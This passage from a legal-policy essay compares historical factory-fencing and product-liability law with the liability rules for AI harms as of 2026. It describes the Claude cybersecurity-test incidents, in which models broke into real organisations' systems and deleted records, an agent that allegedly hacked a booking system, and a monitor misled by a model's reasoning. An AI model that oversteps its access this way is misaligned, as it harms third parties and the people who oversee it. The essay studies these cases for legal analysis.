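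*Liriano v Hobart* (1998) gave workers another way to hold makers liable despite the rule. Luis Liriano, also seventeen, was feeding meat into a grinder at a grocery store when it caught his hand. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard but no warning against using it without one, and someone had since removed the guard. The New York Court of Appeals held that a maker who was not liable for the design because of *Robinson* might still be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable alteration. The New York Appellate Division's *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co* cites the case for a different exception to *Robinson*, which covers products that makers deliberately build to be usable without a safety feature.

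The federal court that finally decided the case thought a warning could have told Liriano something useful even if, as Hobart could argue, everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. He may have known that the grinder could take off his hand without knowing that it was supposed to have a guard. Had he known, he could have asked for one or refused the job, though a seventeen-year-old new to the work might have done neither. The jury also seems to have doubted that a label would have achieved much, since it put only 5 per cent of the blame on Hobart and the rest on the store.

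### How much came from fencing law

Section 17 came directly from the older fencing Acts. It was enforced by a fine, and it let sellers leave a part uncovered if its position made it just as safe, an alternative that Parliament had given occupiers in 1878. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 continued this approach by requiring people who designed, made, imported or supplied equipment for use at work to make it safe so far as was reasonably practicable. Parliament expressly prevented injured workers from suing for a breach of that duty.

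Judges developed the maker's liability for damages from sources other than the factory Acts. Cardozo drew on cases about poison, scaffolds and a coffee urn, and Traynor drew on the law of sales. Neither cited a factory Act, and nor did Cooke in *Micallef*. When American judges did cite fencing statutes, in *Campo* and in the lower court in *Bexiga*, they used them to explain why the guard was the employer's job. In those cases the old law delayed the maker's duty to fit a guard. Gifford treats strict product liability, like workers' compensation, as a response to new technology, and finds that American courts later moved back towards standards based on fault.

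The reasoning offers a better case for continuity. The New Jersey court held that a worker's mistake did not excuse the absence of a guard meant to protect him from such mistakes. English and Australian judges had already reasoned in much the same way about occupiers in *Hindle* and *Bourke*. But a court could reach this conclusion by considering what a guard is for, without having read a factory case. Fencing law may have helped more by creating a demand for guards. Bexiga's expert could point to specialist firms that sold them, and Micallef's to designs that were thirty years old. This evidence made it much harder for a maker to say that nothing could have been done.

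The maker's duty was also less strict than the occupier's. Cooke accepted that a maker could defend himself by showing that a guard would make the machine unworkable or too expensive to sell. An occupier had neither defence, because his duty was absolute.

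## Who answers today for harm done by an AI system

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general statute on who pays when an AI system harms someone. In December 2026, an injured person has to rely on product liability, negligence, or a law written for one kind of machine.

Product liability is changing most in Europe. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 directive that made producers strictly liable. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

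### Software as a product in Europe

The 1985 directive defined a product as a movable thing, and lawyers argued for decades over whether that included downloaded software. The new directive expressly covers software, whether a firm builds it into a device, sells it by itself or runs it on its own servers. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems among the products the directive covers. A company that sells access to a model by subscription is therefore a manufacturer, even though nothing physical reaches the customer. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

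Under the directive, a victim can sue the maker of a component as well as the maker of the finished product. If a robot injures someone because of a fault in the model that controls it, both the robot's maker and the model's developer may have to pay. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that only uses the robot is not liable under the directive, even if it uses the robot badly.

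Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they did not use solely for work, and loss of data that they did not use professionally. If an AI agent wipes a company's servers, the company has to seek compensation under its contracts or national law.

Liability still depends on a defect, not carelessness, but a product now also counts as defective if it is less safe than the law requires. An AI system can do harm without being defective. If a program that reads scans misses one tumour in a thousand and good doctors miss fifty, the program may be as safe as anyone could expect. In that case, a patient whose tumour it missed would get no compensation.

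The new directive applies to products sold after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which reports a correction to the original date. The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026". Products sold earlier stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This could matter a great deal for AI, because developers keep changing models that customers already use. A model released in October 2026 might come under the new directive after a large update the following spring, and the parties would then have to argue over whether the update was substantial.

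### Who must prove the defect

The victim still bears the burden of proof. Proving a defect is hard when the developer holds all the records, so the directive helps victims in two ways.

The first, disclosure, lets a victim with a plausible claim ask the court to order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an easily accessible and understandable form, which Reed Smith thinks may mean compiling and classifying it. A developer could not comply by delivering ten million lines of raw logs. The Belgian government acknowledges that this goes further than Belgium's existing rules on producing documents.

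The second kind of help is a set of presumptions. The court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant failed to disclose the evidence it had to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm while someone was using the product in an ordinary or foreseeable way.

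If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) describes a wider presumption for complex cases. If the victim faces excessive technical difficulties even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

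The wider presumption will help victims more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact before they accept it, so a victim there gains a lot from only having to show that a defect is likely. She would gain much less in a court that already decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities. Finland and Sweden have also drafted the "excessive difficulties" condition less strictly than the directive does, and Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this. A business group, the European Justice Forum, wants the European Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

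In most countries a developer can still use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland does not allow it, while Germany keeps it for most products. The defence could matter for AI because developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. A developer might say that no test known to science would have revealed a particular response to particular circumstances. The victim would answer that everyone in the industry knew models sometimes do unexpected things. Courts will have to decide whether a known general tendency counts as a discoverable defect. If it does, the defence will give developers very little protection.

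A directive does not bind companies until countries write it into national law. In late summer 2026, by Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expecting to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not. Where a government is late, a person hurt by an AI system may have to sue under the old law.

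### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including a deployer's carelessness. If the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The claimant could also have asked for evidence about high-risk systems.

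In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone harmed by a deployer's carelessness therefore still has to prove the whole case under national negligence law, usually without the help with proof that the Product Liability Directive gives claimants against a manufacturer.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability rules after a series of incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing. The Product Liability Directive is weakest for incidents during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test and damages a stranger's property therefore has a good defence. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament,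 discussed with Jahangir the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many firms involved in an AI system.

### Blaming the system's autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

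Suppose a landlord's AI agent cancels the electricity supply to the wrong flat, and a tenant's insulin spoils in the fridge. The landlord cannot use the defence that the agent acted on its own. A developer that admits it tested the agent badly also seems unable to argue that the agent's decision was an independent act that broke the chain of causation.

But AB 316 does not give the tenant a new claim. She still has to show that the landlord or the developer was negligent, or that the agent was a defective product. Defendants can still raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else should share the blame. The landlord can say that he set the agent up sensibly and that nobody could have predicted what it would do. That is close to the autonomy defence that the statute forbids, since an agent's choices are hard to predict largely because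 it makes them itself. Judges will have to decide how much of that defence a defendant can bring back as evidence about foreseeability.

Under the preamble to the European directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court must also consider the product's ability to go on learning when it decides whether the product was defective. The directive is more useful to a victim than AB 316 because liability under it does not depend on carelessness.

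Autonomy causes a different problem in criminal law. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a computer and no person intended it to, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the same point at a Senate hearing, describing intent as a standard written for human perpetrators (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

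### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

In the best-known American ruling, in May 2025, Florida federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app. Garcia sued after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products.

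Conway treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia complained about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She was deciding only whether the case could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the point. In 2020, however, a federal appeals court had held that a program that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law.

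Conway's distinction may be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. A chatbot harms people through what it tells them, and American law strongly protects speech. An agent can cause harm by acting, for example by deleting a stranger's files, which is hard to describe as an idea or an expression.

Whether software alone counts as a product rarely matters when it is part of a physical machine. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third to blame for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed one bystander and badly injured another. The jury put the other two-thirds of the blame on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The victims had no prior relationship with Tesla, but the car was plainly a product, so the plaintiffs did not have to establish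 that software alone could be one.

Congress could settle the matter with the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill of September 2025 that would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Developers would be liable for defects, and deployers for harm they caused by substantially altering or misusing a system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* states that the law would cover any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier, and that foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* called it unclear whether the administration would support the bill.

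Other proposals would protect developers or require less of them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, described in VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, would give developers a safe harbour from some lawsuits if they published information about their models. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the models would remain liable for malpractice.

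### Naming the person who must pay

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in an accident that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself. A cyclist hit by such a car has to prove that it was driving itself and caused the accident, but does not have to prove that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the cyclist was careless too, the court reduces the award.

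This rule leaves the technical dispute to the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts, and the cyclist does not have to wait for the result. Even if the owner had failed to install an essential software update, the insurer would have to pay the cyclist and then claim the money back from the owner.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves this rule in place. It also requires that, before a vehicle may drive itself, the government authorises it and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, accepts responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. A regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat cannot be guilty of most driving offences while the car drives itself. If the vehicle needs no one in that seat, a licensed operator has its own duties. The government said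 in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

The British scheme therefore makes one organisation responsible for paying the victim and another for preventing the accident. It depends on drivers' insurance against injuring other people, which has been compulsory since the 1930s, so Parliament could attach the new liability to an existing policy. No such policy exists for an AI agent that works on the internet.

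The European Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, puts its duties on the manufacturer. Manufacturers must still keep people away from dangerous moving parts, by design or by guards. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow the machine to be corrected at any time. Where machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess the machine before the manufacturer can sell it. A firm that substantially modifies a machine takes over the manufacturer's duties.

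The EU's AI Act overlaps with this regulation. As adopted in 2024, it classed AI that performs a safety function in such machinery as high-risk, which would have required a manufacturer to satisfy both laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for AI built into products until August 2028 at the latest. Neither law gives an injured person a right to damages, but both can help her get them, because under the product directive a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. If a warehouse robot left its permitted area and broke a worker's leg, showing that it had left the area might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

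In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be liable under existing law. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms in October to report incidents and repair any harm, but this gave victims no legal basis to sue.

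Members of Congress have drafted several answers, none of which is law. They differ mainly in how much fault a victim would have to prove:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026, the subject of Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), would impose a duty of care. So would a draft by Senate negotiators in September, which would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
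- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Hawley described it as making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal as well as civil penalties.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft that Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
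- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Like the British insurance rule, the SAFE AI Act's clause picks one organisation in advance, so that an injured stranger does not have to work out which firm in the chain was to blame. It picks the developer, which can change the model, but it would help victims most if, like Trahan's draft, it applied to careful developers as well as negligent ones. The bill's sponsors promised civil penalties and left states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A civil penalty, like the old factory fine, need not go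 to the victim. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the bill's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not take effect for eighteen months.

### A stranger, an agent and nobody careless

Suppose Dale runs a small web-design firm in Ohio. He tells an AI agent to remove duplicate pictures from a client's website. The site links to the online archive of Nora, a self-employed photographer who has never dealt with Dale or with the agent's developer. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the archive's software, gets in and deletes 40,000 of Nora's photographs and their backups. Some are pictures of her children. The rest are her professional work, and losing them costs her $60,000.

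The developer had trained the agent to stay within the accounts it was given and had paid competent outsiders to test it. No test had shown anything like this. Dale had given the agent clear instructions and access only to his client's site, and had checked its work as often as the developer advised.

Nora would lose a negligence claim against either Dale or the developer on these facts. The developer had taken reasonable care against the risk, though it could hardly call the risk unforeseeable after the break-ins by AI models in 2026. Dale had also been careful, so he would not need to blame the agent's autonomy, a defense that AB 316 would bar if he worked in California. Nora could not rely on vicarious liability either. Dale might have had to pay if an employee of his had broken into the archive to finish the job, but the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee or as a person who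 can commit a wrong. The hacking statute would not help her, because neither Dale nor the developer intended a break-in.

That leaves product liability. Nora would have to persuade an American court that the agent was a product and that it was defective. In many states she would need an expert to describe a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. Courts also often refuse product claims for purely financial loss, so she might have to show that deleted files count as damaged property. An expert's fees could easily use up much of the $60,000.

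Nora would be better off in Lithuania, which has implemented the new European directive, if the developer had put the agent on the market after 8 December 2026. Breaking into a stranger's archive looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court might presume that the agent was defective. The developer could then be liable even if it had been careful, unless it could prove that nobody could have discovered the problem. But Nora could claim only for the family pictures, because the directive does not cover data used for work, which accounts for nearly all her financial loss.

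Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, had cases like this in mind. Stanciuc reports that he thinks an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. Ohm was more confident in the courts. He told the senators that the common law could apply old principles to new situations, though he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Ohm may be right about what judges will eventually do, but someone has to pay to bring the case that persuades them, and Nora has little reason to spend more on a lawsuit than she has lost.

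The Hawley and Murphy bill would probably not change the result, because neither Dale nor the developer was reckless. Trahan's draft would take away the developer's main defence, that it took care. The SAFE AI Act's clause on unintended actions against third parties fits the break-in almost exactly, and under it Nora might have to prove little more than what the agent did and the loss it caused her.

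## Which rules transfer to autonomous AI systems and which do not

Nora's case is imaginary, but AI models did break into strangers' computer systems in 2026. The best-documented incidents involved Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. These incidents are a useful test of the old rules because two companies shared control of the models, neither company intended harm, and the victims had no connection with either.

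### Four break-ins during testing

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can hack, which helps it decide what safeguards they need. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. The model runs without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three tests that went wrong. Another company, Irregular, built the practice networks. According to the instructions given to the models, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models got into the systems of three real organisations. In one case a model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

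In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise. But in September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Researchers reran parts of the incident that worried them most, adding stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide their actions or had pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

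Anthropic resembles both the machine-maker, because it trained the models, and the occupier, because it was running them for its own purposes when they did the damage. Irregular is more like Holt, who owned the shed where Kay's weavers worked. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that both had missed chances to catch it. Meta, whose model hacked another company during a test, also pointed to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

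Nobody in these incidents closely resembles the mill-worker. The organisations harmed were more like the farmer whose haystack caught fire when a traction engine passed, because they did not work beside the models or earn anything from them. The models behaved rather like an overlooker who breaks a rule to get a job finished, but a model has no money and no court can fine it.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would treat an AI program as an agent that creates risks but has no intentions, and hold the people and organisations behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. A firm could not lower its duty by using a program in place of a person, so Anthropic's position would be no better than if a human tester had broken in. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want the law to attribute an AI system's conduct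 to people and firms without making the system a legal person.

### The organisation in control

The Factory Acts placed the duty to fence on the occupier. This worked because he usually controlled the machines, the building and the people in it, and because a factory had an address where an inspector could find him.

Several firms may control an AI system. The developer shapes its general behaviour, the deployer gives it tasks and passwords, and a third firm may build the network it works on. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) add that an AI agent's behaviour is partly random and adaptive, which makes human control hard to separate from machine control. A court might therefore be unable to identify one firm that controlled a particular act.

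The rule can still work if the law names one firm in advance to pay the victim and lets that firm recover the money from whoever failed to take a precaution. The 1897 Act did this when it made an occupier compensate his contractor's workers. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic would pay the outside organisations and then work out with Irregular who had left the connection open. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes to its testing "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An occupier's duty to fence worked in much the same way, though Anthropic was not writing about compensation.

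The rule fails when nobody can find the person in control. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable person in that position, which is most likely when anyone can download and run the model. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (2026), Hong Wu proposes exempting non-commercial, fully open-source systems from liability to encourage their development, but accepts that open release may increase misuse. Under that exemption, a person harmed by a system that an anonymous user ran would have nobody to sue.

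### Careless users and known precautions

After *Hindle*, an occupier had to expect his workers to make ordinary mistakes. He could foresee them because weavers repeated the same movements all day, and anyone watching could see what went wrong.

AI developers can study their users' mistakes far more thoroughly than a mill owner could. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from tests and training, for further incidents. Developers also know that people give vague instructions and grant more access than a task needs. Ayres and Balkin would make designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, and would not accept a warning as an excuse for careless design.

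The open connection and the failure to tell the models which systems they could attack were ordinary mistakes of this kind. A model that stays within its limits only when everyone sets up the test perfectly has the same fault as a loom that is safe only when the weaver makes no mistakes. Anthropic accepts that its models should behave well even when other protections fail.

But AI systems can also do harm when the user has made no mistake. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. No developer could have predicted that exact act, but after the summer of 2026 every developer could foresee that an agent might break into a system to finish a task. Courts could require only that the general danger was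 foreseeable, as they did when metal waste unexpectedly pulled a man's hand into a drill.

The 1844 Act went further than a foresight standard by naming the parts that occupiers had to fence. Parliament could do this because a shaft's danger was visible, fixed in place and the same every day, and a known type of fence removed it.

Some precautions for AI are nearly as definite as covering a wheel. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test networks had been isolated from the internet as intended. An inspector could look for an open connection as factory inspectors once looked for uncovered wheels. If the law required isolation for hacking tests, the inspector would not have to prove that the particular model was dangerous.

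A precaution against the model's own behaviour is much harder to specify. In July, Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another thousand runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of not showing it. Yet when Anthropic recreated the main features of the incidents in a simulated test, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The behaviour had been rare because the circumstances were rare. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a real system with signs of a simulation.

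Newer models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of the recreated tests. Anthropic is unsure how well this predicts their behaviour outside a simulation, but a factory inspector would not have accepted a guard that failed that often. A model can also cause checks on it to fail. One monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated.

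A rule requiring isolation would also miss some cases, such as a separate incident in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Regulators could list required precautions for particular uses of AI, such as isolation or live monitoring, but they would still need a general duty to cover dangers the list left out. Parliament adopted the same arrangement for machinery in 1891.

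### Official approval and the victim's consent

Under the 1878 Act, an occupier whom magistrates had cleared over part of a machine could not receive the largest fine if that part later injured someone. This was hard on workers even though a cog-wheel changes little from year to year. A similar rule for AI would be worse because a developer can update a model overnight and a deployer can give it new tools, so the system that causes an injury may differ from the one that was cleared.

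Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal behaviour this serious. If a regulator had approved the models on the basis of those checks, and the approval had protected Anthropic from later claims, the outside organisations would have lost their right to damages because the tests missed the problem. A developer should get some credit for cooperating with a regulator, but a court could give it by treating the approval as evidence of care, limited to the version and use that the regulator examined.

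The old defence that the victim had accepted the risk is even less useful for AI agents, because a stranger whose system an agent enters has not chosen to take any risk. Judges came to distrust the defence even for workers, who usually had little choice about staying beside a dangerous machine.

One victim was a security company that routinely runs unfamiliar software to check it for malicious code. It knew such software could be dangerous, but under *Smith v Baker* knowing about a danger is different from agreeing to bear the loss. The models also got into some systems through weak passwords, and a court could reduce those victims' damages for carelessness without rejecting their claims.

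Consent matters more between businesses. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay by a critic of using injury law to govern AI, stresses that liability strongly shapes American innovation. Companies can limit their exposure by contract. A developer and a large customer both have lawyers and can reasonably agree who will pay if a model deletes the customer's files. But their contract cannot fairly bind strangers, and a rule that left AI liability entirely to contract would put strangers in the position of Winterbottom, the injured coachman. Employees would also need protection, since an employer could make them accept the risk as a condition of the job, as happened after 1880.

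### Fixed payments without fault

The 1897 Act gave injured workers a fixed payment whether or not anyone had been careless. It suited factories because accidents were frequent enough to insure against, each worker had an employer who could pay, and lost wages gave a simple measure of the harm.

Driverless cars come closest to meeting these conditions. Gifford expects that if every car drove itself, injuries would probably fall by 90 per cent or more. The remaining crashes might be worse, because cars would travel faster and closer together. Victims would also find it harder to prove who was responsible, because the evidence would be in computer code, possibly from two cars and the road network. He favours a scheme like workers' compensation, in which an agency would award limited payments funded by car-makers and road-system operators. He thinks only Congress could make it work, because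 manufacturers sell in every state.

Gifford also explains that many employers supported workers' compensation because they feared that the defence of common employment was about to collapse and leave them facing juries. AI developers could support a no-fault scheme for the same reason if verdicts like the one against Tesla become common. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* also treats workers' compensation as a precedent, describing it as better than lawsuits at preventing and compensating injuries.

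Other scholars want to keep the courts involved. Gifford cites David Vladeck, who would make the creators of driverless cars strictly liable for accidents that nobody can explain, with courts awarding the damages. Vladeck points to studies finding that no-fault car insurance saved less in legal and administrative costs than its supporters had expected. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that fear of mass claims does not justify replacing lawsuits with a fund. Gifford concedes that limited payments give makers less reason to be careful, and that regulators do not always correct for this.

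In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme covering all physical injuries from AI, including those caused by robots and medical systems as well as cars. He sets three conditions: the manufacturer or deployer must be able to reduce the risk at the lowest cost, consumers must have too little incentive to avoid it themselves, and the remaining accidents must be independent enough of one another to insure. He would not cover investment losses, because a market crash hits everyone at once and an AI adviser cannot control it.

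Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability may make people pay twice for the same cover. A patient whose health insurance covers her hospital bills would pay for that cover again when she bought an AI medical device, because the price would include the maker's insurance against the same bills. If this extra cost exceeds the value of the added safety, strict liability leaves her worse off. The objection is strong for hospital bills but much weaker for harm that few people insure against, such as the loss of Nora's photographs. Geistfeld leads a project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, whose statements of the law often influence judges.

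A fixed scale of compensation also does not suit digital losses. Two people may each lose 40,000 files, but one loses a lifetime's work and the other loses only spare copies. Limiting a stranger's damages is also harder to justify. American workers gave up the right to sue in exchange for a much more certain payment, while a stranger has made no bargain with the developer. Legislators could remove the need to prove fault without limiting damages.

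A shared compensation fund could repeat the mistake of the mill-owners' fund of 1855, which charged members by horsepower whether or not they fenced their shafts. Suppose ten AI developers of equal size pay equal shares into a fund, and one of them could spend $2 million on monitoring that would prevent $5 million in claims. Its contribution would fall by only $500,000, leaving it $1.5 million worse off. If each developer's contribution matched the claims against it, the same spending would leave it $3 million better off.

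For common accidents, large developers could pay into the fund according to their own claims records. Rare accidents would produce few claims, so the fund would have to inspect its members and charge more to those with poor precautions, as the better boiler insurers tried to do. The law could let the fund pay damages, so that victims receive their money, but forbid it to pay members' fines.

### The developer's share

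Courts made machine makers liable partly because only the maker could change a dangerous design. This reasoning applies strongly to AI, because a deployer can restrict what a model has access to but usually cannot retrain it.

The old objection that a maker loses control after the sale is also weaker for AI systems. Reed-Prentice could not watch what its customer did to the safety gate. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it, change it or switch it off long after the customer starts using it. The developer loses that control only if it gives away or sells a copy of the model.

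*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues that developers should face the same product liability rules as the makers of cars and power tools. In the United States those rules are less strict than they sound, because, as Hyperdimensional notes, the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement moved claims about defective design closer to negligence. In both the United States and Europe, product liability rules may also not cover a model that the developer has never sold, such as the internal research model in one of the Claude incidents.

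Scholars disagree most about whether a careful developer should have to pay. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, starts from the view that machines can be much safer than people and that the law should encourage their use. If a manufacturer proved that its system was safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would apply negligence instead of strict liability and judge the system's actions as if a person had taken them. The Claude incidents look negligent by that standard. Anthropic itself wrote that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths to which Mythos 5 had to go, that this was no longer just a test.

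In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil takes the opposite view and compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which American law holds people liable for harm even if they were careful. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* suggests making the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it jointly liable on this basis.

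Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, replies that AI is not a single activity, since an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than a demolition robot. He would rely mainly on negligence and product liability, with special legislation for activities that could cause a catastrophe. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also want different rules for different uses and kinds of harm. Henderson's objection is a good objection to strict liability for everything that contains AI, but a weaker one to a narrower rule for hacking tests, which few organisations run and which can harm strangers when one connection is left open.

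In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard but would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the developer could still win by showing that it had been careful. This is close to what the judges did for Byrne after the barrel of flour fell on him.

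The outside organisations would have a reasonable claim under any of these proposals, because Anthropic has acknowledged that it and Irregular missed several precautions. The choice between them matters more in a case like Nora's. Ramakrishnan's rule would get her claim to a jury, but she could still lose if the developer had been careful. Under Weil's rule, she would win if the court classed the agent as abnormally dangerous.

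The federal hacking statute also lets victims sue for some losses (Alston & Bird, 2026). However, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability for an autonomous agent as an open question.

### Harm that nobody notices and losses nobody can pay

A weaver always knew when a machine had taken her finger, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the break-ins, so they would never have sued if the company had kept quiet. Even victims who know may not sue. Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems OpenAI's models entered in July 2026, does not plan to, according to its chief executive.

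Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI announced its own incident, but a developer that expected to pay damages for everything it found would have had less reason to look. A Victorian occupier risked only £5 by hiding an accident that could cost him £100. A reporting duty for AI would need a penalty larger than the damages a developer could avoid by staying silent. It would also need outsiders who could examine the developer's records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, wide access to its records and staff.

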